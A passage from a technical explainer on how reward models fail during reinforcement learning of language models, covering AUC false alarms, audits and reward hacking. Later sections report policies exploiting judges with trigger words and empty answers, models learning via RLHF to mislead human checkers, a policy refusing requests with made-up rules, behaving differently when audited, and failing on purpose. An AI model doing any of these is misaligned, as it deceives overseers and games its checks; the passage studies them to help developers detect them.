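With continuous updating, earlier online methods improved for a while and then became sharply worse. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. The constant would cancel in GRPO, which subtracts a group mean, but this algorithm does not subtract one.

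A developer can sometimes get fresh labels from old human work. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy was a judge that learned to write critiques of pairs of answers. People had already written critiques for some pairs. Another language model compared each new critique with the human one, so a single human critique could label any number of rollouts. At every step, the researchers used these labels to update a second reward model, which then scored the critiques that had no human counterpart. A frozen copy of this reward model gradually lost accuracy during training, while the updated one stayed accurate. The whole method lengthened each training step by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

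Fresh labels can still do harm if an improved policy's rollouts no longer contain the failures that the reward model has to catch, as happened in Cieślak and Łubiński's simulation. Older failures should therefore stay in the training set.

### Retraining on the reward model's own labels

The easiest way to get new labels is to have the reward model produce them. When Chen and Pan refreshed their reward model this way, its agreement with the outside scoring models recovered only briefly each time. Over five rounds of 2,000 training steps, the peak rank correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

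*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a similar idea. A small added network predicts the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. Training then raises scores above this prediction and lowers those below it, ignoring scores too close to it. Average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on a chatbot test, up from 51.7%.

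Replacing the prediction with each group's actual average score cut benchmark accuracy to about 69%. Training the reward model for longer on its old preference data alone reached 76.4%, so the new labels added at most 0.9 points.

The benchmarks are fixed sets of answers, and a reward model can become more consistent on them while missing new mistakes in the policy's rollouts. Chen and Pan instead measured agreement on the current policy's own pictures, which is what matters for a repair. A reward model that accepts polished mistakes will label them as good, and training on those labels can only confirm the error. Moya and colleagues' theorem supports this, because self-made labels contain no outside information about which accepted rollouts are wrong.

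### Matching the repair to the fault

Auditing a random sample of current rollouts and recording their scores is usually enough to distinguish the main faults. The last column assumes that each label comes from a person or a reliable check, not from the reward model.

| Fault | What the audit shows | Repair | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Success rate has changed, TPR and FPR have not | Add logit(new s) − logit(old s) to each score's logit, or do nothing if the reward is the logit and training uses GRPO | Enough to estimate the success rate |
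| Poor calibration | Good rollouts still score higher, but the share that is good at a given score is wrong | Refit the map from scores to probabilities | Several hundred or more, across the range of scores |
| Random errors at a steady rate | Errors have no link to the content of the rollout | Correct the rewards, or tune the learning rate and KL penalty | Good and bad rollouts, to measure TPR and FPR |
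| New exploitable error | Accepted bad rollouts share a feature | Penalise the feature, or retrain on examples of it | Examples of the exploit, and good rollouts that resemble them |
| Lost ranking ability | Good and bad rollouts from the same prompt get similar scores | Retrain on current rollouts, or reweight old labels if new ones cost too much | Fresh labels on current rollouts, plus older failures |

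## How an improving policy can make a good reward model look bad

Repairing a fault that doesn't exist can do damage, even if the repair would be right for a real one. This happened in Cieślak and Łubiński's simulation, where a false alarm triggered retraining of a checker that was working perfectly. The alarm came from how the loop measured the checker, and that measurement gets worse as the policy improves.

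### What AUC measures

The alarm tracked AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, counting a tie as half. Suppose two good rollouts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.4. The good rollout scores higher in two of the four possible pairs, lower in one and the same in one, so AUC is 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. A perfect scorer has an AUC of 1, and a random one has an AUC of 0.5.

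AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots TPR against FPR as the acceptance threshold moves from strict to lenient, and the area under it equals the chance just described. For a reward model that only accepts or rejects, AUC is (1 + J) / 2.

AUC seems well suited to an alarm because it does not depend on the success rate. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains that, for medical tests, changing only the ratio of positive to negative cases leaves AUC unchanged. AUC would stay at 0.90 in story A, where the policy really improves, but fall to 0.70 in story B, where mistakes become more convincing.

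This works when the reward model is supposed to judge success as a whole, but can fail when it is one component of a larger reward.

### A component that scores one of two conditions

Many rewards combine several requirements. For example, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups the criteria of a grading rubric and counts a group as satisfied only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Cieślak and Łubiński study the simplest case, in which a rollout is good only if it meets two conditions, and one component scores the first condition.

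One of their examples uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policy has to put its final answer in a box, and the answer has to be right. The component checks only for the box. Their reported rates give these counts per 1,000 answers, before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed and right (good) | 302 | 647 |
| Boxed but wrong | 118 | 333 |
| Not boxed | 580 | 20 |

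Let q be the share of failures that meet the first condition. Before training, 118 of the 698 failures had a box, so q was 0.17. After training, 333 of the 353 failures had one, so q rose to 0.94.

To find the component's AUC against full success, pick a random good answer and a random failure. With probability 1 − q, the failure has no box. The chance that the good answer then scores higher is the component's AUC on its own failures, or "own" for short. With probability q, the failure has a box but the wrong answer. The chance that the good answer scores higher than one of these is "cross". Therefore:

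AUC = (1 − q) × own + q × cross

A perfect box checker always scores a good answer above an unboxed one, so own is 1. But it gives every boxed answer the same score, right or wrong, so those pairs all tie and cross is 1/2. Its AUC is:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 1/2 = 1 − q/2

With the counts above, this falls from 0.92 to 0.53, barely better than chance, even though the checker never makes a mistake. Training has removed nearly all the failures that the checker can detect, so those that remain are mostly wrong answers in boxes, which the checker was never meant to catch.

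Medical prediction models can look inaccurate for a similar reason. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to the warning and prevent the drop, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

### Results for engine designs and mathematics

Cieślak and Łubiński also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to design small rocket engines. Each design had to meet a target mass and be feasible, meaning it could be printed and would fit the available space. The component predicted feasibility. Both this policy and the mathematics policy were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse outputs.

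| | Engine, before | Engine, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2.6% | 13.4% | 30.2% | 64.7% |
| Outputs meeting the first condition | 26% | 87% | 42% | 98% |
| q | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUC against full success | 0.802 | 0.532 | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Same, for a perfect component | 0.833 | 0.515 | 0.922 | 0.519 |
| AUC on the component's own failures | 0.951 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

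The q and AUC values are averages over prompts, so they differ slightly from the pooled counts above. In both tasks, the component's AUC against full success fell almost to chance, while its AUC on its own failures hardly changed. An earlier engine run with fewer training pairs gave the same result, with AUC against full success falling to 0.512.

AUC can fall early. In the first 250 steps of one engine run, q rose from 0.34 to 0.95 and AUC dropped to 0.54. At that point, only 9% of designs were fully successful.

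The changing mix of failures explains most of the fall in AUC. Across 57 comparisons, the formula 1 − q/2 predicted a trained policy's AUC with an average error of 0.026, compared with 0.257 when assuming that AUC had stayed at its earlier value.

A change in the mix of failures does no harm if the component can also detect the failures that remain. Feasibility has two parts, and training changed which part caused most of the infeasible designs. In one run, 93% of the remaining infeasible designs were printable but too large. But the component's AUC for feasibility stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 in every trained policy in this comparison, because it had learned to recognise both kinds of failure.

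### When AUC carries no information about the component

Suppose a developer knows that AUC is 0.75 and q is 0.6, but doesn't know cross. If cross is 1, own is (0.75 − 0.6) / 0.4, or 0.375, and the component is worse than chance at its own job. If cross is about 0.58, own is 1, and the component is perfect at it.

If q is 0.8 instead, every value of own from 0 to 1 is possible. In general, AUC carries no information about own once:

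q ≥ the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC

The four main engine runs were all past this point, with q above 0.91 and AUC between 0.49 and 0.58. Only a direct check showed that own was between 0.94 and 0.99. Seeing every rollout's score barely helps. In the heart-recording study described below, it reduced the share of prompts past the threshold from 37% to 34% for one language model and left it at 48% for another.

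### When a worse component gets a higher AUC

A developer might also use AUC to choose between two versions of a component. Suppose version f is better at detecting its own failures, but version g happens to pick up some information about the second condition. Then g gets the higher AUC once q exceeds:

q* = f's lead on own / (f's lead on own + g's lead on cross)

A perfect feasibility check has an own AUC of 1 and a cross AUC of 0.5. The learned engine component had 0.966 and 0.519, so it trailed the perfect check by 0.034 on own AUC and led by 0.019 on cross AUC. The two have equal overall AUC when q is q* = 0.034 / 0.053, or 0.64. The actual q was 0.97, which is above q*, so the learned component had the higher overall AUC, at 0.532 compared with 0.515 for the perfect check.

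This reversal does not always occur. On GSM8K, the learned box checker had a cross of 0.489, below the perfect checker's 0.5, so it was worse on both counts and could not rank above the perfect checker at any value of q.

A scorer that predicts full success achieves the highest possible AUC. Like a perfect component, it ranks rollouts that break the first condition last, but it also ranks the rest by their chance of meeting the second. Choosing components by this AUC therefore favours general predictors of success over accurate checks of a single condition.

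A test on 5,427 Reddit comments showed a much larger reversal. The component looked for the absence of annoyance, while the full target was the absence of both annoyance and gratitude. The component's AUC was 0.679 for the absence of annoyance but only 0.442 for the full target. Mixing in a score for gratitude lowered the first AUC to 0.570 and raised the second to 0.681. Cieślak and Łubiński found this pairing by searching for a clear case after another pairing gave an inconclusive result, so the test shows that the reversal can happen in real text but not how often it does.

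### Retraining a component that still works

The ECG study tested what happens when a developer acts on the false alarm. Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, two small language models, specified programs for finding heartbeats in electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. A good program had to find the beats accurately and stay within limits on memory, computation and delay. The component predicted whether a program stayed within those limits.

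For each language model, Cieślak and Łubiński trained two versions of the component on programs written before DPO. One was a small neural network and the other a set of decision trees. They then retrained each version on programs written after DPO, using one of three sets of data:

- programs labelled by full success
- the same programs labelled by whether they met the limits
- the same programs labelled by the limits, plus an equal number of older programs with the same kind of label

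The recordings came from 12 people. The researchers retrained on data from half of them and tested on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. This is how well each component then separated programs that met the limits from those that did not, measured by AUC on programs written before DPO:

| Component | Before retraining | Success labels | Limit labels | Limit labels plus older programs |
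|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, neural network | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama, trees | 1.000 | 0.567 | 0.765 | 1.000 |
| Phi, neural network | 1.000 | 0.908 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Phi, trees | 1.000 | 0.519 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Success labels did the most damage because they trained the component to reject programs that met the limits but found heartbeats poorly. The limit labels were correct, but training on them still failed badly in one case. The trained policies seldom broke the limits, so the new data contained few examples of programs the component had to reject. Adding older programs restored those examples and prevented the damage.

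The researchers had recorded six predictions before the main run, although a pilot had informed the first three. Five held:

- After DPO, a component trained only on limit labels had a lower AUC against full success than versions trained partly on success labels.
- Retraining on success labels cut AUC for the limits by at least 0.05 in all four settings.
- Adding older programs kept that AUC within 0.01 of its original value.
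- The last two results also held for programs by Gemma, a third language model that had supplied no training data.
- When the neural networks screened programs, retraining on success labels let through more that broke the limits.

The failed prediction was that retraining on success labels would raise AUC against full success by at least 0.05 for both Phi components. AUC rose by 0.042 for one and fell by 0.012 for the other. Retraining therefore did not reliably improve even the metric that had triggered it, and a loop that retrained until that metric recovered might repeatedly damage the component.

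### The simulated alarm

The simulated alarm, run after the main study, reused these components. It compared each original component's AUC for predicting full success before and after DPO, and switched to the version retrained on success labels if the AUC had fallen by at least 0.05. The falls ranged from 0.06 to 0.33, so the alarm went off in all four settings. The switch lowered the average AUC for the limits from 1.000 to 0.719.

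The researchers also used the components to screen 16 candidate programs for each task. After the switch, the chosen program broke the limits on 17.9% of tasks, up from 14.8%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 53.0% to 49.1%. Most of the violations were unavoidable because none of the 16 candidates for those tasks stayed within the limits.

Raising the alarm threshold to 0.25 left only one false alarm, but the results were still worse than with no retraining. An alarm based on AUC for the limits themselves never went off.

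Much of the damage came from using the wrong labels. According to the table, the average AUC would have been 0.94 instead of 0.719 if the simulation had switched to the components retrained on limit labels. The one bad result with limit labels also came from Llama, and most of the trained Llama policies wrote the same program in at least 78% of their valid outputs. A policy with more varied outputs might give a component more to learn from.

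Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a large language-model judge or train a policy online against a retrained component. A large judge might forget less than a small network or a set of trees. Their components checked fixed resource limits, which are easier to define than most human judgements. The harm from success labels appeared in all 40 comparisons, but these used overlapping splits of only four settings.

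### Auditing a component on its own failures

To fix this, the developer measures the component on the condition it is meant to score. They sample failures from the current policy, label which condition each one broke, and compare the component's scores for failures that broke its condition with its scores for good rollouts.

As q rises, own failures become rarer and the audit needs more labels:

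failures to label = own failures needed / (1 − q)

In the ECG study, about 19 own failures were enough to estimate the AUC of the heartbeat accuracy component with a typical error of 0.05. Finding that many takes about 40 labelled failures when q is 0.5, 390 when it is 0.95 and 1,900 when it is 0.99. Cieślak and Łubiński's bound holds for any component, but it requires about 440 own failures to be 95% sure of an error below 0.1. They also prove that any estimator using only a random sample of current failures needs more labels as q approaches 1.

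When the policy no longer breaks the condition at all, no number of current labels is enough. The developer can then add stored failures from an earlier policy. If an audit tool reports only an overall AUC, the developer can run it on two mixtures with known values of q and solve for own:

own = (q₂ × AUC₁ − q₁ × AUC₂) / (q₂ − q₁)

For a perfect component, which has an AUC of 0.9 when q is 0.2 and 0.6 when q is 0.8, the formula gives (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 1. The two mixtures should have very different values of q. In tests on the ECG data, the typical error was 0.01 to 0.02 with q at 0.2 and 0.8, but 0.075 to 0.09 with q at 0.45 and 0.55. Two ordinary checkpoints cannot replace the mixtures, because the component may rank the newer policy's failures less well. A developer who can see the individual scores can skip the formula and compare the stored failures with good rollouts directly.

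Stored failures also belong in the retraining data. In the Reddit test, a component trained with only eight annoyed comments had an AUC of 0.545 on its own task. Adding 80 random comments raised this to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed ones raised it to 0.606. Finding those 80 by random sampling would have taken about 1,430 labels.

However, testing the component on old failures cannot show whether it misses new kinds of mistake, which is why a fixed test set did not reveal the decline of Chen and Pan's frozen grader. A developer therefore needs old failures to check that the component still catches known kinds of mistake, and new failures to look for kinds it misses.

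### Which alarms this affects

The false alarm requires a component that scores one condition, fresh rollouts, and labels for full success. AUC is not the only statistic at risk. For the perfect box checker, the counts above give:

| Measured against full success | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 72% | 66% |
| FPR | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Youden's J | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Pass rate minus success rate | 12 points | 33 points |

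Any of these numbers could set off an alarm. The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails if the developer uses the box checker's pass rate to estimate full success. With the old error rates, the estimate after training is (0.98 − 0.17) / 0.83, or about 98%, when the true success rate is 65%. Label shift does not hold because the failures have changed from mostly unboxed answers to mostly boxed ones.

The conditions for this are common in language-model training. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trained models to write peer reviews and reply to them, rewards for format and tool use reached their maximum within the first 100 steps. The researchers kept these rewards because the models could lose those abilities without them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when a fixed rubric stopped distinguishing between a policy's answers, the cause was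 almost always that every answer met all the criteria. This stops GRPO from learning, but the old rubric is still scoring correctly, so the remedy is a harder one.

The argument does not apply when the reward model is meant to judge full success. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* scored whole answers, so comparing its scores with the answer key was a fair test. The argument also does not explain the rise in false positive rate that Zhou and colleagues found when judges assessed solutions from stronger solvers. Those judges also had to assess whole solutions, and their ability to reject wrong ones was not clearly related to problem difficulty.

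A fall in a component's AUC can also reflect a real problem with the component. In another engine experiment, Cieślak and Łubiński trained a different kind of design generator to optimize the component's scores directly. The component rated the generator's designs as almost certainly feasible, with an average score of 0.9999, but only 1.8% were feasible.

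## How a policy that exploits errors defeats the estimates

The engine-design generator came to exploit its component's scores, which required no intent. Such a policy behaves the same way whether or not anyone checks, so an auditor can find its errors in the stored rollouts. If a policy behaved differently when it expected a check, its audited rollouts might not resemble the rest. The training experiments below concern the first kind of policy.

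### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared random errors with errors tied to something in the answer. The task was to add and subtract decimals, so the researchers always knew the right result. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, each time with a different fault in the checker. These are the shares of new sums that the trained models solved per attempt:

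| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
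| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. The formatting fault did too, because the models learned to avoid the mark. The last three faults let the policy learn to earn reward for wrong answers. With the 10% tolerance, FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every rollout then passed, so GRPO-style training had little signal left, and the success rate stalled.

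The two trigger words had such different effects because each came with its own style of answer. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of ordinary, mostly correct working. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code, pretended to run it and made up the output.

The researchers measured this difference with a feature's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that rollouts with the feature would get from a perfect checker. With one right answer in a group of four, as in the first section's example, a phrase that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58) / 2, or about +0.58. The researchers trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

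| Trigger | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |

The first two phrases were about equally associated with wrong answers, but only the more common one came to dominate the model's outputs. The rarer one faded as the model learned to solve the sums. Phrases associated with correct answers spread even when they were rare, and the success rate then stalled at a middling level. A developer who suspects a trigger can make the same comparison with audit labels by checking how common it is and whether rollouts containing it succeed more or less often than others for the same prompt.

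The checker's initial false positive rate (FPR) did not predict how well the trained models would perform. When the researchers kept only the half of the tolerance band above the right answer, or only the half below it, the checker passed fewer wrong answers at first. But the trained models were worse, especially OLMo, apparently because the reward now pushed them consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

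The effect also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other models did not harm it. An audit of its rollouts would have shown an FPR of zero and missed the fault.

### Collapse onto the errors of real judges

Policies also find faults that researchers did not plant. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only opening phrases such as "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these even though it had the correct answer for comparison. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the outputs ended up as "Thought process:".

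Other judges from the same period had similar faults. GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. One specialised checker accepted a single space as correct on 67% of problems from a standard mathematics set.

The hardened judge described earlier comes from *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025). The eight collapses before the repair occurred in 20 runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, ten on each of two sets of mathematics problems. A run counted as a collapse if it ended with at least 200 false acceptances among 8,000 outputs. The worst run had 5,629, and only 7% of its accepted answers were right. Across all the runs, 88% of the false acceptances were empty outputs. A 7-billion-parameter policy solved more problems and exploited the judge less, with 96 to 191 false acceptances per run.

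Li and colleagues also tried a judge that had looked much safer, because none of the strings that fooled the other judges worked on it for more than 4% of problems. Yet all five training runs against it collapsed, and it falsely accepted about half of the outputs. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, this judge made up an answer while grading and then approved it. The earlier test contained no unfinished solutions, so the judge's low FPR on that test did not reflect this flaw.

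### What exploitation does to each estimate

Suppose the policy in the first section's example still produces 400 good rollouts in every 1,000, but has learned to get more of its bad ones accepted. Hacks rise from 120 to 480, and only 120 bad rollouts are rejected. The pass rate is now 84%, FPR is 0.80, and J has fallen from 0.70 to 0.10.

The damage to the estimates depends on what the hacks look like. Crude hacks, such as empty answers, fool the reward model but don't resemble the reference successes. Lookalike hacks resemble the references in every way that the estimator can measure. Ignoring sampling error, the estimates of the success rate are:

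| Method | Crude hacks (truth 0.40) | Lookalike hacks (truth 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Rogan–Gladen, old error rates | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| PPI, old labels | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Random audit, reliable auditor | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random audit, auditor fooled by lookalikes | 0.40 | 0.88 |

MPE counts lookalikes as successes because irreducibility fails, as in the earlier geometry example. It handles crude hacks better than methods that rely on old error rates, because it never uses the reward model's verdicts. If the pass rate rises while the MPE estimate stays flat, crude hacks are one possible cause, and checking a few accepted rollouts would show whether they are.

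The 0.40 for crude hacks depends on the good rollouts still looking like the references. If exploitation led the policy to begin every rollout, right or wrong, with "Certainly", the MPE estimate would fall towards zero, as it does when a classifier can recognise human-written references.

The old error rates give equally bad estimates for both kinds of hack, but the estimates are sometimes impossible, which reveals the problem. The Rogan–Gladen estimate exceeds 100% whenever the pass rate exceeds the old TPR, which is 90% here. If every rollout passed, the estimate would be 114%. If sampling error can't explain an impossible estimate, the error rates must have changed. But this warning comes late, because the estimate is already 91% when the true success rate is 40%.

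### Why random audits notice late

A random audit by a reliable auditor gives the right answer in both columns of the table, but a new hack has usually earned plenty of reward before the audit finds it. If the policy writes 256 rollouts per step and the developer audits ten of them, each rollout that contains the hack has a 3.9% chance of being audited. On average, the first one audited is the 26th that the policy has written, and one time in 20 the policy writes more than 75 before one is audited. These numbers don't depend on how fast the hack spreads.

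How fast a hack spreads determines how much time is left to act. If a hack starts in one rollout in 10,000 and doubles every ten steps, the audit takes about 77 steps to reach a 95% chance of including at least one rollout with the hack. By then the hack is in 2% of rollouts, and about 45 steps later it is in half of them.

An auditor may not recognise a new hack from one example. In the running example, 12% of rollouts were already false acceptances before training. If a new hack appears in another 2% of rollouts, precision falls only from 75% to 72%, well within the 6-point margin of error from auditing 200 accepted rollouts. An auditor who records why each bad rollout passed might notice what the new ones have in common before the drop in precision is detectable.

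A long clean record is weak evidence that the reward model has no such fault. The self-praise shortcuts described earlier spread only after more than 450 steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports two planted faults that never spread. The researchers suspect that the policy wrote the rewarded pattern too rarely to discover it, and that longer training might have changed this.

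### When a repair exposes the next error

Retraining the reward model to reject a known hack can increase the advantage that another hack receives. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight rollouts, six pass by a common hack, one passes by a rare hack and one fails. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +0.38. If the retrained model rejects only the common hack, the rare one is the only rollout that passes, and its advantage rises to +2.65, seven times as large. A correct answer in its place would get the same advantage, so the outcome depends on whether the policy finds correct answers or the second hack more often.

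Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by adding 20,000 opening sentences to its training data, all labelled as wrong answers. The new judge accepted almost none of the ten phrases and symbols they tested. Li and colleagues later found other strings, at least one of which fooled the new judge on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the problem set.

They put their own repaired judges through a similar test. The first column of results uses strings held out from the repair, and the second uses 3,954 strings from a fresh search:

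| Repaired judge | First test | New strings |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, basic repair | 32.25% | 31.00% |
| Omni-Judge, repair balanced across types of string | 10.00% | 12.25% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 0.50% | 8.75% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.42% | 10.25% |

These figures are the shares of test problems on which at least one string fooled the judge, so most of the strings may fail on any given problem. The measure can only rise as a test set grows. The new set was about seven times as large as the first one for Omni-Judge, so its size may explain part of the increase for the other judges. The strings also replaced the whole answer, and a policy would have to discover such a string by itself.

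The Qwen3-30B repair prevented the eight collapses in training, but two of the ten runs on the first problem set still drifted into very short answers. Li and colleagues did not run further rounds of repair and training, so nobody knows whether the remaining weaknesses would shrink with each round or only change.

The repair also makes the old error rates useless for tracking. A developer who measured the new FPR on known hacks would record 0.42% for the last judge, but the rate might be much higher for a policy that has found a string that fools it. It is safer to measure the FPR again on the policy's own rollouts, after the policy has had time to adapt.

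### When the auditor is fooled too

Suppose a share e of all rollouts are bad ones that the auditor accepts as good, and the auditor never rejects a good one. Then:

audited success rate = s + e

If the true success rate is 40% and e is 10%, the audited rate converges to 50%, and labeling more rollouts doesn't remove the error. If the developer knows only that e is at most 10%, an audited rate of 50% means the true rate is between 40% and 50%, ignoring sampling error.

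A constant e would do little harm to tracking, because it shifts every estimate equally. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a similar argument. It scored a policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one, and it treats a growing gap between their scores as the sign of hacking, because a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove a trend. But e can change even when the auditor's error rate is fixed. If the auditor accepts 20% of bad rollouts and the success rate rises from 40% to 60%, e falls from 12% to 8%, and the audit shows a gain of 16 points instead of 20.

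Training can also increase e. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check models' answers about long passages and solutions to programming problems, before and after the models were trained with ordinary reward signals. Checkers had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Across the three set-ups, approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed, so a developer tracking approval would have thought the models were improving. The models invented supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the checkers thought of.

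Wen and colleagues call this effect unintended because nobody designed the reward to encourage it. The models were small by today's standards. The checkers also had little time, but audits usually have time limits too.

A policy can also fool a machine auditor it was not trained against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the large model gpt-oss-120b taught a smaller judge by example and also served as the independent auditor. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against the smaller judge earned higher and higher scores from the auditor. The researchers read about 100 of the policy's outputs, and in every one it refused the request, cited a made-up rule against it and praised its own refusal. Rewriting the auditor's instructions to warn about this did not help.

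The auditor's role in training the judge seems to have mattered. When the judge learned from the auditor's verdicts but not its reasoning, policies still learned to fool the judge, but the auditor gave them low scores, which exposed the problem. A developer should therefore avoid auditing with the model that taught the reward model. But an independent auditor can also be fooled. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the first policy's creative writing to a much stronger model's about 90% of the time.

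A standard benchmark can have the same weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one policy learned to praise itself. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its score on a general chatbot test graded by a language model went from 10.3 to 10.5.

Auditors who use the same rubric as the reward model also miss what the rubric omits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a weak judge and a strong one. The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often, but both made nearly the same mix of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was only on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a judge gives high marks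 to answers that offer empty assurances instead of the required content.

Even with the strong judge, panels that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while panels without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. If graders in some audits judge only whether the answer is good, without using the rubric, they can catch faults that the rubric leaves out.

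Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses no auditor. They sample answers from the policy while it can see the rubric, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the measure correlated with the reference panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. It could be a useful early warning, but it can't replace an audit, because two policies with identical probabilities get identical values even if one policy's accepted answers are right and the other's are wrong. Moya and colleagues used the same argument for training records.

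### When behaviour depends on being checked

An audit measures how a policy behaves under audit conditions. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time on prompts that look like tests and 40% of the time otherwise, an audit that uses a special set of test prompts will estimate a 90% success rate. That estimate is a poor guide to how often the policy succeeds in the rollouts that training reinforces.

Sampling stored rollouts avoids this error. The developer saves every rollout with its full record and chooses the audit sample at random only after the policy has finished writing, so nothing distinguishes the rollouts that will be checked from the rest while the policy is writing them. A policy that expects occasional audits may behave differently from one that expects none, but the random sample still represents what the policy did in that run.

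The sample does not show how the policy would behave in another setting, such as customer use, if it could tell the two settings apart. Random selection also does not reduce e, because a bad rollout that would fool the auditor does so whether the developer picks it in advance or afterwards. Planting known bad rollouts measures the auditor's error rate only for mistakes somebody has already recognised, so a low result doesn't put an upper limit on e.

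A policy could also lower the measured rate by failing on purpose. If it can solve 60% of the prompts but solves only 40%, a reliable audit gives 40%. That figure is correct for adjusting the reward model's scores, because those scores apply to the rollouts the policy actually writes, but it understates what the policy can do. Repeating the audit on the same prompts with an earlier checkpoint could reveal the drop, but it wouldn't show whether the policy was failing on purpose or had lost the ability.

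## Using audits to correct rewards during training

Hacks keep receiving full reward while evidence for an alarm accumulates. A developer can instead use each audit to correct rewards immediately, without changing the reward model. Before every update, the developer runs a stronger, more resource-intensive check on some of the accepted rollouts, then removes the reward from any that prove to be hacks or penalizes them.

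### The break-even audit rate

Let a be the reward for a pass, b the reward for an honest failure and c the reward for a caught hack. If the developer audits each accepted rollout with probability p, a hack earns on average:

expected reward = (1 − p) × a + p × c

A hack stops paying when this falls below b, which happens when:

p > (a − b) / (a − c)

With rewards of 3.5, 0.5 and −2.5, the break-even rate is 3 / 6, or one half. If a caught hack gets the failure reward, c equals b and the rate is one. The policy then never gets a lower reward for hacking than for failing, even if the developer catches every hack. With a penalty of −11.5, the rate drops to 0.2, so heavier penalties seem to reduce the number of audits needed, much as a higher fine lets a railway employ fewer ticket inspectors.

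The formula treats each rollout by itself and compares a hack only with a failure. GRPO compares it with everything else in its group.

### Why a hack gains most when few rollouts pass

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, worked out what an audit does under GRPO. (They are a different team from the one behind *AdvJudge-Zero*.) In a group of K rollouts where k pass and the rest get the failure reward, each pass has an advantage of:

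√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k)]

The standard deviation here is slightly larger than in the first section, so the advantages are slightly smaller. In a group of 16, a lone pass gets an advantage of +3.75. With four passes, each gets +1.68, and with 12, each gets +0.56. A hack therefore gets the largest advantage on a problem that the policy otherwise fails.

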